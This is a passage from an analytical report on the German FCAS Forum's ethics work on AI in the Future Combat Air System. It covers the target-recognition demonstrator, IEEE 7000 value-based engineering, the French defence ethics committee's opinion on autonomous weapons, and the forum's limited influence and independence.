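Recognising a vehicle is only part of deciding whether to attack it. When a participant raised this in October 2021, the reply was that the AI in the demonstrator helped only with classification. The scenario also contains a harder question that the operator never has to judge, which is whether the attack is lawful at all. The purpose of the mission is to destroy a power relay station near Affoltern am Albis, a Swiss town, which the SA-22s are protecting, and civilians probably depend on the electricity too. At the end of the meeting, participants were still asking what the ethical challenge in the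 scenario was.

A year later, according to the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2022, the presentation of the demonstrator included a comparison with medical triage, where people already make life-and-death decisions with AI and the law covers them. The comparison is of limited help because doctors in triage are trying to save the people they are sorting.

### No published results

Participants had asked in October 2021 whether such a tool would reduce errors or create new ones, but there is no published answer. Osswald and colleagues report no error rates for the detector and no results from user tests, although their software records users' reactions. The forum's minutes contain neither. Koch's design had users search for vehicles both with and without AI, which would have made a useful experiment, but no results seem to have been published.

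The developers wanted the simulator to start discussions, which it can do without any measurements. But an authority deciding whether to certify target recognition will want to know how often it is wrong, in what weather and against what camouflage, and whether operators catch the mistakes.

Later work by others shows one way to get closer to a test. *REBAR* (2026) breaks five ethical principles down into 135 observable items and uses them to score a simulated drone as it searches for targets such as a mobile radar. It is doubtful that such a score captures ethics, but an outsider can at least dispute a particular observation. The published material on the demonstrator contains nothing comparable.

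### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

On a slide from March 2023, Koch and Grohs ask whether the demonstrator could serve as a "value elicitation process". The term comes from value-based engineering, a method that Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business presented to the forum in October 2020. She was co-initiator and vice-chair of the IEEE 7000 standard from 2016 to 2021, according to *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM* (2022).

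Spiekermann lists the standard's four main processes in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*. The target recognition examples below are illustrative and do not come from the forum.

1. *Explore the concept and its context.* The team defines the system, how people will use it and whom it affects. Those affected indirectly count as well, such as the drivers of ordinary trucks.
2. *Elicit and prioritise values.* The team asks these people what the system could do to the things they care about. Spiekermann told the forum that this often produces up to 200 values. Management then has to rank them.
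3. *Identify ethical value requirements.* The team breaks each core value down into specific qualities and demands. Protecting civilians might lead to the demand that the software never label a truck an SA-22 while a tarpaulin hides the launcher.
4. *Design according to risk.* Engineers ask what could defeat each requirement and choose a safeguard to match the threat.

A transparency process runs alongside these and includes a register of the values and the decisions about them. According to IEEE (2021), the standard makes values traceable from the first concept to the system design. Its main advantage over ALTAI is that developers begin with their own system and the people it affects, rather than with questions written by someone else, and a critic can later look up why they chose a particular safeguard.

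The forum's members were interested but not entirely convinced. The FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2020 record an objection that the method would only produce another "industry list", the sort of catalogue of principles that Spiekermann had just criticised companies for selling to the press. The argument was that values are volatile and it would be easier to stick to virtues. Participants also asked how so much analysis could fit the time and money available. Spiekermann asked whether FCAS was about protection or power, and was told that it needed both.

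Koch wanted to apply the standard to FCAS from the beginning, but the minutes of October 2022 stated that it "may not be fully applicable". According to the FCAS Forum's minutes of March 2023, the standard's developers first conceived it for non-military uses, and participants heard reasons why it might not fit FCAS. The minutes do not list those reasons.

Koch's slides for that talk, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung* (2023), suggest some possible reasons. They set out ten principles of value-based engineering. Among other things, an organisation should avoid partners it has no control over, include critical stakeholders, publish its value priorities, and consider not investing in a system at all on ethical grounds. A company making a smart toy could do all this, but Airbus could hardly do it with a partly secret weapon that three governments had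 ordered and several companies were building together. The people most affected would also include those attacked with the weapon.

Koch's slides also say that developers find it very hard to specify in any detail the behaviour they want from an AI system, and soon cannot understand how it works. IEEE 7000 does not solve these problems. ISO, which adopted it as an international standard that November, notes that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms (ISO, 2022). The method can help a team write down that the detector must not mistake construction trucks for launchers, but the team would still have to find out whether a neural network meets the requirement.

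Hofstetter used IEEE 7000 for a military system as the person responsible for values in GhostPlay, a research project on AI for combat decisions funded by a Bundeswehr research centre. The study grew out of interviews with ten German officers, whom Hofstetter calls an unrepresentative sample. The officers named dozens of different values, from a love of adventure to restraint, although answers often begin to converge with ten or twelve people. One general predicted that others would call it ethical "when we win and the others lose". If a stakeholder gave that answer, management would have to rank it against other stakeholders' answers, such as a bishop's.

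## What influence the forum had

No known contract, technical requirement or government document adopts any of the FCAS Forum's proposals. This is limited evidence that the forum had no influence, because the documents most likely to contain its proposals are not public. In the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Projekt Future Combat Air System* (2024), the German government told members of parliament that the first requirements for the system were in papers it had written with its partners. Without outsiders knowing, one of these papers could, for example, require the display to show why the software marked a truck.

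### The programme

The government answered 104 questions from the conservative opposition, and neither the questions nor the answers mention the forum or the ethics of AI. This is weak evidence about the forum's influence, because the opposition didn't ask about either subject. The government also classified eleven answers, but the questions they responded to were mostly about money, schedules and cruise missiles.

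The opposition also asked which criteria would decide whether the programme entered its next phase, in which companies would develop demonstrators that could fly. The government named performance, innovation potential, governance and ambition. "Governance" could in theory include human control of weapons, but in an arms programme with three governments it more likely means who makes which decisions.

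There is better evidence that the programme influenced the forum. In *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde*, the theologian and forum member Ueberschär quoted a requirement from the defence ministry's concept study for FCAS, which Airbus and the French aircraft maker Dassault were carrying out. Representatives of different parts of society were to accompany the technical development from ethical and legal points of view, among others. She wrote that setting up the forum apparently fulfilled this requirement. If so, the founders were partly meeting their customer's request. But the requirement, as she quoted it, doesn't oblige anyone to follow the representatives' advice.

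The forum's clearest effect was on Airbus' own spending. The timeline by Koch and Grohs lists a decision at the April 2021 meeting to build the Ethical AI Demonstrator, which Airbus then paid for. But Airbus and two companies that later became its contractors had brought the first sketch of the demonstrator to that meeting, so the members may have approved a plan more than they proposed one.

In March 2023, Koch and Grohs suggested attaching the demonstrator to a larger simulator for users of the combat cloud, in a laboratory where the German Air Force, which would use the real system, could give feedback. They called this a "proposed extension" in their slides, and there is no published report that it happened. Their timeline ends with a new technology roadmap, then four months away, and the question of whether it would implement the forum's insights.

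### France and Spain

The founders had promised to extend the forum across borders, but according to the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2020, the engineers still had no official exchange on ethics with either partner country. At that meeting, John Reyels of the Foreign Office gave a talk on how France differed from Germany. He said that Germans were more critical of technology, while the French armed forces enjoyed high prestige. He added that France was a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and saw military intervention around the world as its duty.

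Reyels did not think that the French cared less about ethics. He pointed out that human control was a basic principle of their armed forces and that both countries had a tradition of codified law. But arguments from the German debate would not persuade them, so he advised against burdening the partners with Germany's domestic controversies. He thought that France might accept guidelines more readily than binding rules. He also looked for incentives, suggesting that a joint code of conduct could lower the risk of escalation and that building legal compliance into the system could help both countries export it.

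Everyone who spoke in the discussion wanted to include France and Spain, but they had different ideas about how. One participant warned that France would feel excluded if the invitation came too late. Another said Spain wanted to be treated as an equal and should join at the same time. There was also a more political worry that the French government would not treat rules for a single weapon system as a technical detail, because they could matter in multilateral negotiations.

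Someone suggested drawing up a list of values across the countries for one critical component of FCAS before going to the politicians. This was probably the most practical idea of the day. Target recognition would have been a good component to choose, because the Spanish side said a year later that it was very interested in its ethics. The organisers promised only to consider a concept for international exchange.

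Colonel Luis Villar, head of the Spanish defence ministry's FCAS office, attended the October 2021 meeting. According to the forum's minutes, Spain had similar discussions at home but had not formalised them, and it intended to take a larger part in the forum. However, the attendance lists for 2022 and 2023 include neither Villar nor anyone else from a Spanish institution. No French official is on any of the lists. Participants heard in 2021 that France had "its own procedures and formats", along with the hope that the two discussions would converge. When that meeting ended, the "Europeanization" of the group was still on their to-do list. In the October 2022 minutes, coordination with international partners was still something they would "ideally" have.

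The members failed to bring in France, which is not very surprising. When they discussed how to invite the French, the French minister already had her own ethics committee and had asked it about autonomous weapons nine months earlier. To take part, French officials would have had to treat a panel convened by a German institute and the German arm of Airbus as that committee's counterpart.

### The French defence ethics committee

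Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, created the committee on 10 January 2020, according to IRSEM's *Brève stratégique* (2021), a paper from the ministry's research institute. The committee had eighteen civilian and military members, according to SDQuébec's *De nouvelles règles éthiques pour encadrer les armes autonomes* (2021). Bernard Pêcheur, a member of France's highest administrative court, chaired it, and its members included General Henri Bentégeat, a former chief of the defence staff. At the forum's meeting in October 2020, one participant said that about 80% of the members came from the defence ministry and called the committee "quite invisible" to outsiders. Two months later, the committee published its first opinion, on soldiers with enhanced physical or mental abilities.

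The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) followed on 29 April. It divides these weapons into two classes. A *fully autonomous* lethal weapon can change its own rules of operation, and so is likely to exceed the limits its commanders set. The committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export such weapons, because they would break the chain of command, give no assurance of compliance with the law of war and violate military ethics. A *partially autonomous* weapon can identify and engage targets by itself, but only within the area, time and conditions that a commander has set after assessing the situation. The committee accepted these weapons if they met its requirements.

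Some of the committee's 25 guidelines are more specific than anything the forum's members published jointly. For example, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, and one partially autonomous weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits unless the chain of command approves it first. The committee also wanted an analysis of risks and values "from the very beginning" of writing military requirements. The forum called roughly the same idea ethics by design, but the committee was recommending it to the ministry that writes the requirements.

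Keisinger and Koch wrote that, for the first time in the history of the Federal Republic, a debate about building in ethical and legal principles was accompanying a major defence project "from the very beginning". The French committee does not disprove this claim, because the claim is only about Germany and the forum met more than three months before the committee existed. The committee also advises on the armed forces in general, not on one aircraft programme. The weak part of the claim is "from the very beginning". German companies and researchers had worked on a national technology plan for FCAS since 2012, by Koch and Grohs' own timeline, and France and Germany had agreed to develop the system two years before the forum's first meeting.

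The committee was much better placed than the forum to influence a decision. The minister had asked it the question, and ActuIA reported that she would comment on the answer once her ministry had studied it, whereas nobody was obliged to reply to the forum. But the committee's task was also easier, since the French government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons and the committee called that decision "unquestionably sound". A body so close to a minister is likely to be heard but may be less inclined to tell her something unwelcome. The forum's mix of peace researchers, clergy and engineers was an advantage in this respect, and some participants wanted to insist on it in any talks with France.

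The committee also continued its work, publishing an opinion on soldiers' digital environment in 2022 and later one on AI in the armed forces, with nine principles and twelve recommendations. The AI opinion, Vie publique's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, cites the EU's AI Act of June 2024, so it appeared more than a year after the forum's last published minutes.

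### The public debate

The organisers worked hard to publicise the forum. Koch and Grohs list talks to NATO researchers, a German-Israeli dialogue in Tel Aviv and a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In February 2023, Koch and Keisinger presented FCAS as a case study in an online talk show at a summit on military AI in The Hague, which had more than 2,000 delegates from over 80 countries. The defence ministry's research director also presented the forum at a conference that month. These events show that people were willing to hear about the forum, but they don't show that any of them changed a policy afterwards.

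Nora Bossong, General Ansgar Rieks and Koch reached a wider public with an article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, apparently on 31 January 2022. The forum's publication list describes the article as covering the forum's ethics-by-design approach. According to Marischka's *Luftkampfsystem FCAS* (2023), the three called the term "autonomous weapon systems" "deliberately misleading" and a politically charged slogan.

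The French committee also found the word "autonomous" ambiguous when applied to machines, and then defined the weapons it wanted to renounce. The complaint about the word is reasonable, but "deliberately" is unfair to the many diplomats and researchers who use "autonomous" in good faith.

The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's book on responsibility and AI in the armed forces, *Bundeswehr der Zukunft*, came out in January 2023. Many of the forum's participants wrote for it, according to the forum's minutes, and it gave their ideas a more permanent form than the minutes did. But the foundation had long been represented in the forum, so the book is poor evidence that the ideas had spread to new people.

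The minutes probably did more for public debate. The FCAS Forum's home page quotes *Die Welt* praising the public discussion of ethics as a contrast to the arms industry's usual secrecy. Marischka, who opposes the programme, used the forum's papers as an important source because so little else about AI in FCAS was public. He took from them the demonstrator's confidence scores and the objection that a pilot has three to five seconds to decide, not thirty. He used both to argue that human control of such a system might be an illusion.

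### Independence and outside criticism

At the launch, Airbus' *Fraunhofer FKIE Create Expert Panel on the Responsible Use of New Technologies* (2020) called the panel "independent". But Airbus had founded it with Fraunhofer FKIE and stood to earn money from building FCAS. Airbus also later paid for the demonstrator, on which Fraunhofer FKIE was a contractor. Neither founder was therefore in a good position to conclude that a function was too dangerous to build.

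The founders' side can reasonably point out that members received no pay, outsiders can read the minutes, and a discussion of ethics by design needs the designers in the room. The last point is the strongest, because a panel of philosophers might have accepted the thirty seconds without question. It justifies having Airbus' engineers attend, but not letting Airbus pick the members and help set the agenda, since the defence ministry or parliament could have convened the same people.

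Ueberschär, an insider, wrote that to give useful advice, the members would need to know what the system was supposed to do and under which rules it would operate, but that the authorities had good reasons to keep this secret. Without such information, the members would stay vague, have little or no influence and risk becoming an "Ethikwaschmaschine", a machine for ethics-washing.

She was just as uncomfortable with the possibility that the panel did influence FCAS, because people whom no democratic body had chosen would then be steering a project for which the government answers to parliament. Secrecy seems to have been the bigger problem in practice, since the members spent much of their time on an invented mission with synthetic video.

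The forum carries her essay on its own website, which counts in its favour. A stronger sign of independence would be a case where the members told Airbus to leave something out and Airbus did. The minutes of the four Berlin meetings contain no such case.

Outside critics have mostly written about the programme rather than the forum. Marischka mentions a Greenpeace study of the programme's cost and work by the researcher Jutta Weber on its greenhouse gas emissions and its need for rare earths. He sees FCAS as the start of a new arms race. These criticisms would hold even if the forum had been fully independent.

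Marischka grants that the forum's members seriously want to keep people in decisions about lethal force, but he doubts that they can prevail. He argues that France and Spain would have no reason to accept a design that loses to faster rivals and sells badly. He also thinks the members are working towards a very broad definition of human control and a narrow one of autonomous weapons, and are therefore probably hindering international regulation. In his view, their work also leaves out two major subjects, the growing autonomy of electronic warfare and estimates of civilian casualties.

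Most of Marischka's criticism is justified. The demonstrator's operator never has to consider civilian casualties, and the German government has since taken a position in the UN talks that combines definitions in the way he feared, although it may not have got this from the forum. He is less fair about the percentages. He suggests that rules of engagement could set a score above which an attack goes ahead, and that this is apparently what the forum means by responsible human control. But a participant rejected that idea in the October 2021 discussion he cites.

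### After the joint fighter

The industrial dispute behind the break in June 2026 was largely over who was in charge. Dassault, which led work on the fighter, wanted more authority over it, while Airbus insisted on the agreed division of work. France and Germany also needed different aircraft. According to *Perspektiven und Zukunft des Future Combat Air System* (Zerbin and Nolte, 2026), a set of questions to the government from the far-right AfD, France wanted a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier. Germany wanted longer range for defending itself and its allies.

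Two years earlier, the opposition had asked whether any draft designs gave equal weight to the three countries' requirements, and the government had answered only "Ja" ("Yes"). Reyels had said that France's nuclear weapons and worldwide deployments set it apart from Germany in the ethics debate, and these differences also made it hard to agree on an aircraft.

Two of the forum's members had considered that FCAS might fail. Ueberschär warned that it could become "the Berlin airport of the Franco-German arms industry", a reference to an airport that opened nine years late. In a May 2023 radio interview, which Marischka quotes, Christian Mölling described FCAS as mainly a way to develop technology and said that something would have been gained even if it failed before there was a finished aircraft.

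Mölling's view fits the forum's subject fairly well. Zerbin and Nolte write that work on the remote carriers and the combat cloud continues. Much of the AI the forum discussed would have run on these parts. German companies led both parts, so French consent may matter less than it did for the fighter. An uncrewed aircraft that searches for air defences raises the same questions whichever fighter it accompanies.

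In August 2026 it was still unclear who would build what. Zerbin and Nolte asked nine questions, none of them about human control. They asked which countries would continue which parts of FCAS, whether the Combat Fighter System Nucleus would be integrated into FCAS or replace it, and whether Germany might join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, work with the Swedish company Saab or develop an aircraft alone.

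Airbus leads Team Gen 6, one of the successor efforts, and could easily bring in the forum's work because its own engineers did part of it. As of December 2026, no known document shows that Team Gen 6 or the surviving parts of FCAS have adopted the forum's proposals or given the panel a role.

The German defence ministry's 2026 AI concept is the closest match to the forum's ideas in current German policy. Like the white paper, it relies on limits that commanders set in advance. But the French committee published the same idea on 29 April 2021, one day before the forum discussed the white paper, and armed forces had used such limits long before then. Several German officials attended the forum's debates and may have taken ideas back to the ministry, but none appears to have said so publicly.
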